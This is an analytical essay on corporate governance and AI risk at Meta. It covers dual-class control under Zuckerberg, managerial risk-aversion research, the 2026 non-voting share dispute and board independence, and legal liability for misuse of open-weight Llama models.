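A hired chief executive cannot spread his risk across many companies as a fund does, and he can lose both his job and his reputation if his company has a disaster. Amihud and Lev (1981), in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, used this "employment risk" to explain why companies buy others in unrelated industries. These purchases make the combined profits steadier, which makes managers' jobs safer but doesn't help shareholders, who could buy shares in both companies themselves. Amihud and Lev found that the data fitted their explanation in two tests, but Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998), in *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*, later challenged their assumptions and method.

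State takeover laws offer a better test. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. Many American states made this harder during the 1980s, and economists have compared companies incorporated in those states with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after each law. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, found that managers whom the laws protected paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, while productivity and profits fell. These managers seemed to prefer an easier job to running a larger company.

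*Playing it Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2014) uses the same laws but compares companies in the same state and industry. After a law passed, the volatility of a protected company's shares fell by about 5%, its cash holdings rose by 13%, and it made 27% more acquisitions. Two thirds of the extra acquisitions took the buyer into a new industry, and the buyer's shares did about 1.2% worse than expected when it announced a deal. These managers worked harder to make their companies safer, at their shareholders' expense. Managers who made more acquisitions were also less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

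The laws are an imperfect experiment, because many companies already had other defences and some had lobbied for the protection. Gormley and Matsa report that their findings held when they left out the lobbying companies and accounted for other laws and court rulings. Evidence on pay supports the general idea. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang found that total risk fell by 8% at companies that weakened their chief executives' incentives after an accounting rule changed.

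In these studies, managers took fewer risks once they became harder to remove, which is evidence against the view that the threat of removal makes companies careful. That evidence alone suggests that equal votes would make Meta slightly bolder.

Zuckerberg fits the pattern only in part. Gormley and Matsa found an increase in diversifying acquisitions only where managers owned an above-average share of the company, and the increase was largest where the chief executive was under 55. Zuckerberg was 38 in January 2023 and owned a far larger share of his company than most chief executives. But they found no such increase at companies with low debt or strong cash flow, and Meta had both. Protected managers at companies like Meta were more likely to let profits fall, which is hard to reconcile with a chief executive who planned to spend at least $135 billion on equipment in one year.

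The pattern would fit a hired manager better. If directors had replaced Zuckerberg with one, that person would have had less to gain from a bold success and more to fear from being blamed for a scandal, and might well have kept Llama's weights private for that reason.

Managers who protect their company do not necessarily protect anyone else. In an earlier study of more than 2,220 companies, Gormley and Matsa examined how managers responded when government officials identified a substance used in their production as a cause of cancer. The managers "started buying other firms", according to Matsa, whom Roberto (2017) quotes in *Managerial Career Concerns & Risk Aversion*. These purchases make a company more likely to survive a wave of lawsuits but do nothing for workers who handled the substance.

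### What a founder's control protects

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) explain why founders want control even if they don't intend to cheat anyone. A founder may believe that his strategy will earn more than investors expect but be unable to prove it to them, a belief they call his idiosyncratic vision. Control lets him keep pursuing the strategy when early results are poor and investors begin to doubt it or him.

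Their main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first company and wanted it to sell cars immediately, while Ford insisted on perfecting the design. They eventually closed the company. Investors also controlled his second company, where they replaced him with Henry Leland, renamed the company Cadillac and successfully sold the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on control of the third, which became the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani argue that investors often cannot tell a temporary setback from a bad idea, so they may stop a good project too early. In a widely held company, the threat of replacement would discourage managers from starting such projects at all. Goshen and Hamdani don't claim that founders are always right, and Cadillac did well without Ford.

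Giving away a model that was expensive to train is the kind of strategy investors might stop too early. This argument supports the view that Zuckerberg's control made open releases more likely. It doesn't show whether the releases were safe or dangerous, because Goshen and Hamdani are concerned with returns that the founder shares with other shareholders in proportion to their stakes, not with harm to people outside the company.

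Their defence of founders also applies less strongly to Meta than to many companies. They think the balance is best when the person in control also owns most of the equity, since he then bears most of the losses from his mistakes. They cite Facebook as an example of dual-class shares, which they say give the founder the most freedom and leave investors highly exposed.

Zuckerberg has a strong financial reason to avoid anything that might ruin Meta. At the share price implied by Gerut's estimate, a little under $600, his stake was worth about $200 billion and made up nearly all of his fortune. Meta's collapse would take most of his wealth but only a small part of an index fund's. The fear of smaller losses probably restrains him very little, because he could lose several billion dollars without any change to his life.

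### How large a loss a founder will accept

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, compare three kinds of company. In a widely held company, managers own little but shareholders can remove them. In a company with a majority owner, nobody can remove him, but he bears most of the cost of his mistakes. A founder who controls the votes with a small part of the equity faces neither restraint. Bebchuk and Kastiel put the limit for a "small minority" at 15% of the equity, so Zuckerberg, with 13.4%, falls under it. (Bebchuk submitted an expert report in a lawsuit over Facebook's share structure, and Kastiel worked on it, so they did not come to the subject as strangers.)

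Their argument turns on the private benefit of control, which is anything the founder gains from a decision and other shareholders do not. It may be money, as when the company buys something from him at a high price. It may also be fame, the size of his empire, keeping his job, or a strategy that "would move the world in a direction that he favors". Let *a* be his part of the equity, *V* the change in the company's value and *B* his private benefit in dollars. He favours a decision if

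*a* · *V* + *B* > 0.

If *V* is negative, he will accept any loss to the company smaller than *B* / *a*. With *a* at 0.134, a decision that is worth $1 billion to him personally outweighs a loss to Meta of up to about $7.5 billion, because his own part of that loss is only $1 billion. The smaller his stake, the larger the loss he will accept:

| Founder's part of the equity | Largest loss he would accept for a $1 billion private benefit |
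|---|---|
| 25% | $4 billion |
| 13.4% (Zuckerberg in October 2026) | $7.5 billion |
| 9.1% (the least he needs for a majority) | $11 billion |
| 4% | $25 billion |

The issue in the last row also arose in 2016, when Zuckerberg's votes approved a plan that would have let him sell two thirds of his shares and keep control with about 4% of the equity. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017. On the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, Bebchuk and Kastiel cited his case to show how a controller can use non-voting shares to reduce his stake without weakening his control. The charter that his holding companies approved in October 2026 would create non-voting shares again.

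In the equal-vote version, Zuckerberg would still own 13.4% of the equity, so he would still bear only about an eighth of any loss. The only new restraint would be the threat of removal. He would then favour a decision only if *a* · *V* + *B* − *p* · *L* were above zero, where *p* is the increase in his chance of dismissal and *L* is what he would lose if dismissed.

How much that matters depends on whether Zuckerberg believes the threat. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite studies finding that chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs over poor results when a board election is near, and Meta elects its whole board every year. But *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that famous chief executives have great power over boards even without formal control, because people regard them as uniquely valuable to the company. Zuckerberg would also have needed only about 39% of outside votes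 to keep his job, and the threat would have faded as Meta's shares recovered in 2023.

The private benefit can also be negative. A founder may dislike a profitable release because he fears the harm it could do, or because he doesn't want to be remembered for it. If avoiding that is worth $1 billion to him, he will turn down up to $7.5 billion of company profit, and investors can't overrule him. The votes that let Zuckerberg pursue a costly ambition would also let him give up other shareholders' profit for safety. Whether Meta was more dangerous under his control therefore depends partly on what he wanted, which the rule doesn't specify.

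### What studies of dual-class companies add

Bebchuk and Kastiel support their theory with studies of real companies. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 and found that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity and less when insiders had more of the votes. Using the same sample, Masulis, Wang and Xie found that as the gap between insiders' votes and equity widened, managers made more acquisitions that lost shareholders money, and capital spending added less value. Billett, Hribar and Liu studied 111 dual-class companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that a wider gap went with worse credit ratings and higher borrowing costs. Companies also carried more debt when managers had more votes, which is a direct sign of greater risk.

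The pattern varies. Belot found that French companies with a wider gap were slightly less likely to make acquisitions, but their share prices reacted worse when they did.

Most of these findings are associations, and founders who choose dual-class shares may differ from other founders in ways unrelated to votes. The American samples also end by 2005, seven years before Facebook went public. In them, controllers with small stakes tend to waste some of their shareholders' money, but such losses don't measure danger to other people. An acquisition can lose shareholders $5 billion without harming anyone else, and a very profitable model may be useful to criminals.

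Evidence on innovation is thinner, but it weakens the idea that only a controlling founder would have backed an expensive laboratory. Aghion and colleagues, whom Goshen and Hamdani cite, found that companies with more institutional investors innovated more, and that the link was stronger where chief executives had less protection from takeovers. Where institutions held more shares, a fall in profits also had less effect on whether the chief executive lost his job. Large investors may tolerate experiments better than the Henry Ford story suggests. If so, a widely held Meta would have been more likely to build and release strong models, and so no safer on this point.

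### Two invented releases

To see how these interests combine, suppose that Meta is considering two open-weight releases, with invented figures for each. The first would earn Meta $2 billion but cost it $3 billion in legal claims and damaged reputation, and it would affect no other company. The second would earn Meta $4 billion and cost it $3 billion, but it would also cause $20 billion of harm outside Meta. A tenth of that harm would fall on other companies in a diversified investor's portfolio, for example through fraud against banks. Zuckerberg values either release at $0.2 billion for his own reasons.

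| | Unprofitable release | Profitable but harmful release |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Meta's value | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 3 = +1 |
| Zuckerberg's gain | 0.134 × (−1) + 0.2 = +0.07 | 0.134 × 1 + 0.2 = +0.33 |
| Diversified owners' gain, all companies together | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Profit-minded board | Refuses | Releases |
| Zuckerberg | Releases | Releases |
| Diversified owners | Refuse | Refuse |

Critics of Zuckerberg's control usually have the unprofitable release in mind. He takes the whole private benefit and bears little of the loss, so he goes ahead where a board would refuse. A small threat of removal would stop him. If he valued keeping his job at 20, a rise of a third of a percentage point in his chance of dismissal would cancel his gain.

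Control makes no difference to the profitable release. The board approves it because Meta makes money from it, and Zuckerberg would approve it even without any private benefit. The threat of removal could make matters worse by discouraging him from holding the release back if he had doubts.

Only diversified owners refuse both. They would lose money on the harmful release because 10% of the harm falls on companies they own. If less than 5% did, they would profit from the release and approve it, although outsiders would suffer almost exactly as much. Most victims of fraud or malware are not listed companies.

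Owning many companies can also make investors less careful. Suppose the unprofitable release saved other companies 3 because they could use a free model instead of paying for one. Diversified owners would gain 2 overall and want Meta to publish, while a board that cared only about Meta would still refuse. The real gain would be smaller, since diversified owners also hold shares in companies that sell models. Even so, an investor who holds shares in every company that builds on Llama has a reason to favor openness that someone who owns only Meta lacks.

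### Do diversified owners behave this way?

In 2023 the campaign group The Shareholder Commons put this argument to Meta's shareholders in *Meta Should Reconsider Its Executives’ Alignment with Its Shareholders’ Interests*. It backed a proposal for a report on whether Meta could adjust executives' pay to reflect the costs that the company imposes on the global economy and the environment. The group argued that diversified investors depend much more on the health of the whole economy than on the returns from any one company. Meta's board replied that such a report was "too broad in scope to be feasible or effective" and would cost shareholders money for no clear benefit. The proposal failed, and in 2026 only 11% of outside votes backed the narrower request on pay and child safety.

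The group's own examples suggest that Zuckerberg's votes were not the main source of the trouble. It cites 2021 *Wall Street Journal* reporting that a 2018 change to Facebook's News Feed had favoured angrier political posts. Employees found a way to reduce the effect, but the company declined to adopt it in full because it would have reduced traffic. Facebook makes money from traffic by selling advertising, and outside shareholders own nearly 87% of the resulting profit, so a widely held Facebook would have had the same reason to refuse.

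Fund managers have weak incentives to enforce their clients' wider interests. Stopping the harmful release above would save diversified owners $1 billion. If BlackRock's clients held 6% of every company, they would save $60 million. At a fee of 0.05% a year, BlackRock would earn $30,000 more annually, which would hardly pay an analyst to study the model. Not every shareholder is diversified, either. Hedge funds that buy into a company to demand changes, and take part of the profits as their fee, have strong incentives to take high risks, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025). Equal votes would have given them more influence at Meta too.

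Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that financial markets "have priced speed, not risk" in AI. They cite one estimate that Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, and they expect that the investors behind such sums will not let laboratories slow down. They do not test this opinion about investors' motives, but it fits the case of a diversified investor who owns both the laboratories and their suppliers.

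The best evidence that some owners act on external harm comes from pollution. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) used data on individual plants and found that companies cut toxic releases, greenhouse gases and cancer-causing pollution after environmental activist investors targeted them. Air quality improved within a mile of the plants. The companies had spent money on new equipment, and the study ruled out lower production as the explanation. This is strong evidence that shareholders can reduce harm when they try, though it does not show that most investors would try.

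In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) studied American companies' greenhouse-gas emissions from 2007 to 2016, allowing for industry, location and other differences. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. Companies owned by private-equity funds did no better than listed ones. Among listed companies, those with more mutual-fund ownership and larger boards emitted less.

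The comparison among listed companies favours outside investors and boards, and it is the closer one to the question because Meta is listed in every version of the counterfactual. But it is only an association. Mutual funds may prefer cleaner companies to begin with, and the largest funds would have owned Meta's shares under either voting rule. Defenders of founder control can also point to the private companies, whose owners answer to no stock market.

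Closer supervision by investors can also have the opposite effect. *Production and externalities*, a working paper that combines a model with company data, finds that when monitoring managers is costly, companies rely more on performance pay, which can encourage production that harms other people. If equal votes had led Meta to tie its executives' pay more closely to short-term results, it might have released its AI products sooner and with less testing.

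These findings about pollution are hard to apply to AI. A factory emits every year and regulators publish the figures, so an investor can ask for a filter and check the next year whether it worked. Nobody publishes comparable figures for the harm a released model causes, and the worst harms people fear from open weights, such as help with biological weapons, may be rare enough to leave no record before a disaster. Investors who wanted to restrain Meta in 2023 would first have had to work out what to ask for.

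## What an independent board could have stopped

Directors are better placed than investors to restrain a company, because they can question managers, read internal documents and reject a plan before it becomes public. Directors who did not owe Zuckerberg their seats could have vetoed Meta's AI decisions only if those decisions reached the board, and would have done so only if they disapproved of them. Critics of his control often assume that such directors would have vetoed some of the decisions.

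### What reaches the directors

Under Delaware law, directors must approve mergers, dividends, new shares and changes to the charter. Most boards also vote on the annual budget and on deals above a certain size. Managers decide nearly everything else, including what to release and when, and report to the directors.

In 2019, Facebook's directors approved a $5 billion privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Shareholders challenged that decision in court, and the parties later agreed to settle, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025). Even where directors have a vote, it can be a formality. Zuckerberg negotiated the $1 billion purchase of Instagram in April 2012 largely by himself, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the directors heard of it when the deal was nearly done.

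Delaware law does not require a board to approve the release of an AI model. Meta (2026) describes its risk and strategy committee's job as "oversight of core strategic business risks and opportunities". Publishing the weights of a leading model would arguably count as such a risk. But oversight means that directors review how managers handle a risk, and managers don't need permission to act. The committee was also formed two months after Llama 4 came out, so it could not have reviewed any of the main Llama generations before their release.

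An independent board that relied on the usual spending limits would probably have missed the releases too. Training a large model costs a great deal, but publishing its weights costs almost nothing, so a release would not have come to a vote if directors approved only large expenditures. They would have needed a separate rule that no weights could leave the company without their consent.

Such a rule would have been easy to follow. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* provide for one regular board meeting a quarter, plus special meetings when necessary. Meta published four versions of Llama 3 between April and December 2024, and a board could have discussed each without holding up the company's other work.

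Without a rule requiring advance notice, even directors whose main task is to supervise AI can be unaware of a release until it happens. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. She said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors were not told in advance and learned of the launch on Twitter.

### How independent Meta's directors are

Nasdaq's test of independence mostly concerns jobs, family ties and payments. A director can pass it and still be the chief executive's friend or share all his opinions.

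Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has been on the board since 2008, passes the independence test. In 2022, 15 shareholders opposed re-electing him and Peggy Alford, a PayPal executive. *Some of Meta's institutional investors urge voting against re-election* (Sagan, 2022) quotes their complaint that the two directors' "lack of independence" was weakening the board's oversight of managers. But in June 2023, a month before Meta released Llama 2, Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that open-source AI should be free to spread, so he would presumably have voted for the release whoever had elected him.

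Directors who may want a job at the company later also have a reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive. Dina Powell McCormick left Meta's board in December 2025 and became the company's president and vice chairman, with a $60 million stock award on top of her salary, according to the governance data company Boardroom Alpha.

According to Boyden's *Meta Sees Red Agenda*, Hillary Sale, who teaches corporate governance at Georgetown University, and other scholars argue that Meta's share structure makes Zuckerberg immune from board input. The best test of this claim is the dispute over non-voting shares, in which directors he could remove resisted him for most of 2026.

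### The plan Facebook dropped in 2017

The dispute began ten years earlier, with the 2016 plan that would have let Zuckerberg keep control with about 4% of the equity. Fortune (2016) reported that he meant to give the new non-voting shares to his philanthropy, and that the terms would also have let him keep control while he spent two years in a government post.

A committee of three directors, including Andreessen, negotiated the terms with Zuckerberg. Shareholders sued, and the court made public text messages that the two men had exchanged. The shareholders argued that Andreessen had been coaching Zuckerberg when he was supposed to be bargaining with him. Facebook abandoned the plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*.

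### Eight months of talks in 2026

In late 2025 Meta's managers and directors concluded that the company would need outside money for AI. New Class A shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's votes, so they considered non-voting Class C shares. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, Zuckerberg liked the idea but wanted to be sure that neither the new shares nor his own future sales would weaken his control. Directors objected that letting him sell shares without losing power would be unfair to other shareholders.

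The board appointed a special committee of directors with no personal interest in the deal to negotiate with him. Its members were Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director and a former ambassador; Charles Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, the chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash. Gerut reports that Xu disclosed his friendship with Zuckerberg and said it would not impair his judgement. The committee met 33 times over eight months (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*).

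Xu, Kimmitt and Songhurst would probably have been directors even without Zuckerberg's votes. The percentages in *Meta AGM Results* imply that in May 2026, while the talks were going on, about 72% of outside votes backed Xu, 91% Kimmitt and 97% Songhurst. Their conduct is therefore some guide to how directors would have behaved at a Meta with equal voting rights.

In June the committee proposed a sunset, a clause that would turn Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares into ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company, or let his holding fall below half of what he owned when Meta issued the new stock. Without such a clause, he can choose who will control Meta after his death. His lawyer replied that Zuckerberg would not give up his power as part of a proposal meant to strengthen the company, according to *Zuckerberg może decydować o Mecie nawet po śmierci*, the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*'s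 summary of *Washington Post* reporting.

In August Zuckerberg asked for 20 non-voting shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. The committee called this "excessive" and offered a dividend that Meta would pay only if California passed a wealth tax, and only in the amount he needed to pay it. Both points come from the shareholders' complaint, as summarised in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). The tax, Proposition 40, was a ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires. It would have cost Zuckerberg roughly $12 billion, according to *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

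By the beginning of September the talks had nearly broken down. The three directors discussed their options if Zuckerberg refused to compromise, including resigning from the board. He then told a larger group of directors at a dinner that he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale in four days. The directors hurried, and by the middle of the month the deal was mostly done.

| Issue | What Zuckerberg sought | What the committee sought | What they agreed |
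|---|---|---|---|
| New non-voting shares | 20 for each existing share | A dividend only if the tax passed | One for each existing share, and more later if Meta's share price meets very high targets |
| His freedom to sell them | To sell without losing votes | Limits on cashing out | A fifth at once; the rest only if he sells or converts as many voting shares |
| His extra votes | To keep them | An end on death, disability, departure or a large sale | No end date |
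| Pay | A large stock package | No package | No package |
| Home | Possibly to leave California | That he stay | Eight years in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters |

Besides fairness, the limits on Zuckerberg's sales affect how large a loss to Meta he would accept for a private benefit. Each new share would carry the same claim on Meta's profits as an old one. If Meta had issued 20 new shares for each existing one and let him sell all of his, he could have kept 60.6% of the votes with about 0.6% of the company. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's arithmetic, a founder in that position would accept a loss to the company of more than $150 billion for a $1 billion private benefit. Méndez (2026) calculated in *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California* that the agreed terms let him immediately sell a tenth of his economic stake. That sale would leave him with about 12.1% of the equity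 and the same votes, and the largest loss he would accept for the same benefit would rise only from $7.5 billion to about $8.3 billion.

The three directors therefore kept Zuckerberg's finances tied to Meta's, which is an achievement for people he could have removed. But they won no concessions on his power. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026) reports that he told them he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting control.

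### Where the lawsuits stand

The first lawsuit that press reports describe in detail was filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 27 October 2026. Two pension and benefit funds of a steamfitters' union and two individual investors accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder, and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms. They say he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty because the tax would apply to anyone who lived there on 1 January 2026, so moving in September would not have exempted him.

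By November there were ten lawsuits, according to Fakti, and the lead plaintiffs included the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS and the Danish pension company PFA. Courts treat a controlling shareholder's deal more leniently if independent directors negotiated it, so much depends on whether the three committee members were independent. According to Dina, the plaintiffs claim that Xu gave at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax. They estimate that Zuckerberg could sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once, roughly twice the likely tax bill, though he would also owe tax on the sale.

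On 4 November the court granted the shareholders a hearing in early January on a temporary ban and turned down Meta's request for a full trial before the plan took effect on 19 January 2027 (Rutz 2026, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Two weeks later Meta promised not to issue Class C shares before or during the trial, which will run from 19 to 23 April 2027. The new charter may still take effect in January, but without the shares it would change little. No court has yet decided whether the directors were independent or the terms fair.

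Google had a similar dispute. It announced non-voting shares in 2012, settled a shareholders' lawsuit in 2013 and distributed the shares in 2014. Under the settlement, it later paid the holders $522 million because the new shares had traded at a discount. Its founders kept their voting majority. A settlement at Meta could likewise pay shareholders without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power.

### What the committee did not dispute

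The committee accepted that the new shares were needed to pay for AI. In May, managers had shown the board forecasts in which Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as autumn 2026. Meta's cash flow after paying for equipment was already negative by $2.1 billion in the third quarter. The committee acknowledged that the company had enough money for its current needs, but it wanted to act early because Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were also raising money. Rijo quotes its view that "timing is important to secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options".

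The directors who resisted Zuckerberg hardest made this argument for keeping up with competitors. They thought Meta should compete quickly for AI money, but they disagreed with him about who should bear the cost and who should hold the votes.

The terms they agreed on include nothing about AI safety. Meta gave its shareholders five reasons for the plan, which concern raising capital, the market for the new shares, limits on Zuckerberg's sales, the targets for further dividends, and his lack of a salary package. The further dividends depend on "extraordinary stock price targets", so he would gain more freedom to sell if Meta's shares soared, however much harm the company's products did to others. In press accounts of the talks, the directors bargain about shares, votes, taxes and where Zuckerberg lives, but nobody asks for a say over model releases or a limit on how Meta spends the new money.

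The committee's apparent silence on AI safety is only limited evidence of how much its directors worried about it. The board had appointed the committee to negotiate a share structure, and a committee with that job would be unlikely to raise biological weapons or malware. Some of the same directors may have pressed Zuckerberg about safety in other meetings. But the talks gave them unusual power over him, because he wanted something he could not easily get without them. Directors who were very worried about his AI policy could have asked for a concession on it in return, and there is no sign that they did.

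### A board that did dismiss its chief executive

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power that Meta's critics want. A non-profit controlled the company, and no founder or investor could vote out its directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned at once. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of the signatories had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive,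 and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The dispute was only partly about safety. Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. But a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development.

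Meta's employees would have found it harder to force Zuckerberg's return by threatening to leave. There were tens of thousands of them, no other company could have hired them all, and they could sell their shares on any trading day. But a model release depends on a much smaller group. If Meta's board had dismissed Zuckerberg in 2023, he could have used his fortune to start a new laboratory and hired the few hundred researchers who mattered most. That laboratory might then have published its model weights without oversight from outside directors.

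Directors rarely have to go that far, however. OpenAI's board tried to remove a popular leader without warning and gave staff and investors little explanation. Telling managers to wait three months for outside tests would have given staff and investors far less reason to rebel. Refusing a release uses less power than dismissing the person who proposed it, and the decision would have been more likely to last.

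### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

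At Meta the committee may add little, because two board committees already deal with risks from AI. It would matter if managers needed its consent to release a model. The auditor could be more useful. Toner's account of ChatGPT suggests that directors may not know what a laboratory is doing unless its managers tell them, and an auditor reporting directly to the board would give them another source. But auditors usually check whether a company follows its own rules, so if Meta's rules allowed it to publish a dangerous model, an auditor could correctly report that Meta had complied.

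The accord also leaves Zuckerberg's votes alone, so he can still replace any director who takes the new committee too seriously for his liking.

### Would directors he could not remove have behaved differently?

Supporters of equal votes can fairly reply to the evidence from 2026 that the committee's members knew Zuckerberg could vote them out, so their strongest threat was to resign, which would have let him choose more agreeable replacements. Directors backed by outside shareholders could have said no. They could also have had Meta sell ordinary shares to pay for AI, even if he objected. Managers who knew the board might refuse a release would have had to explain the risks to directors much earlier.

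This argument is convincing about money and votes. The directors already wanted limits on Zuckerberg's power, and in May 2026 outside shareholders cast 85% of their votes for a proposal that would have ended his majority. If all shares had carried equal votes, he could not have vetoed that proposal or similar limits.

Zuckerberg's voting control is a less convincing explanation for the directors' wish to keep him. The committee thought it "critically important" that he keep leading the company from California, and Mint reports that directors feared his departure could hurt it. A chief executive can threaten to leave with or without a voting majority. If all Meta shares had carried equal votes, Zuckerberg might even have made the threat more credibly, because leaving would not have meant giving up control of the company.

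The power to refuse also matters only when directors disagree with the chief executive. In the share dispute, he stood to gain at other shareholders' expense, so directors had an obvious reason to object. An open-weight release that helped Meta but harmed strangers would not have given them the same reason. Andreessen would have favoured it, and the three who negotiated in 2026 would have objected only if they cared about people they had no duty to represent. An independent board would have been most likely to stop a release that also threatened Meta, for instance through a lawsuit or a scandal.

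## Whether lawsuits and reputation would have held Meta back

Directors who feel no duty to strangers might still stop a harmful release if they expected it to hurt Meta. People who think a widely held Meta would have been more careful often argue that risky AI decisions bring lawsuits, fines and scandal. Dispersed shareholders and their directors, they say, fear these consequences more than Zuckerberg does, because his votes keep him in his job whatever happens. On this view, those shareholders and directors would have made Meta wait, test more or keep its models private. How far the argument holds depends on which AI decision is at issue, and on whether companies without a controlling founder were in fact more careful.

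### Who pays when a stranger misuses a model

Suppose a fraudster downloads Llama, retrains it to remove its refusals and uses it to steal from a bank's customers. The customers could sue the fraudster, but they would recover their losses only if they could find him and he had money. To win a negligence claim against Meta, they would have to show that Meta owed them a duty of care, that publishing the weights breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Causation is probably the hardest of these to prove. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime by somebody else breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the damage, unless the company should have foreseen that kind of crime. Meta could also argue that the fraudster would otherwise have used another model.

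To win a product-liability claim, the customers would have to persuade a court that a file of parameters is a product, and that the defect was there when Meta published the file and did not come from the fraudster's changes.

In May 2023, two months before Meta published Llama 2, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected an attempt to hold technology companies liable for a terrorist attack. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed by Islamic State in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law for letting the group use their services. The Court sided with the companies largely because they had given the group only what they gave everyone. The ruling interpreted one statute, but it could have somewhat reassured lawyers advising a board on Llama 2.

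Meta's licence for Llama 2 moved part of the remaining risk to users. It disclaimed any warranty, forbade a list of harmful uses, and required users to cover Meta's costs if someone sued Meta over their use of the model. A bank that built a faulty financial advice tool on Llama might have to pay Meta's legal bills. But a licence binds only the people who accept it. The victims of a fraudster who used Llama never did, so they could still sue Meta, and Meta could not recover its costs from a criminal it couldn't identify.

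Legislators have not settled whether AI developers are liable for what others do with the model weights they publish. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers of the most expensive models over catastrophic harm if they had failed to take reasonable care. The European Union's new product-liability rules treat software as a product, but they cover only products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Neither measure would have applied to Llama 2 or Llama 3 on release. No American court appears to have held a developer liable for what a stranger did with its published weights.

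Meta's closest experience of misuse by an outsider is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British consulting firm obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through another developer's app and used it for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The scandal has cost Meta billions, but because of its own conduct rather than the firm's. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 agreement to get users' permission before sharing their data, according to Claims Journal (2025). In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading public statements about privacy, according to KRWG's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). A company that publishes model weights makes no comparable promise to the people whom a criminal later harms. A board worried about lawsuits could reduce the company's exposure by saying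 less about safety while still releasing the weights.

Fear of lawsuits might even favour open weights. If Meta runs a chatbot itself, it sets the rules, keeps records of the conversations and answers to regulators for both, but if it publishes the weights, somebody else runs the chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product-liability claims over a chatbot app could go ahead. The parties later settled. There is no similar ruling about a downloaded model, so the argument that lawsuits would have held Meta back is weakest for misuse by unknown third parties, which critics of open release fear most.

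Damage to Meta's reputation did not hold it back either. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta replied that the use was unauthorized, and released another Llama model the following month. Some of Meta's own legal staff had objected to open release, so the risk was known inside the company.

### Lawbreaking and bad bets in Delaware

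Directors might also fear being sued themselves. Delaware's courts have recognised a duty of oversight since *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid large penalties over its payments to doctors. Directors breach this duty if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they have one and deliberately ignore its warnings. Shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that the judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

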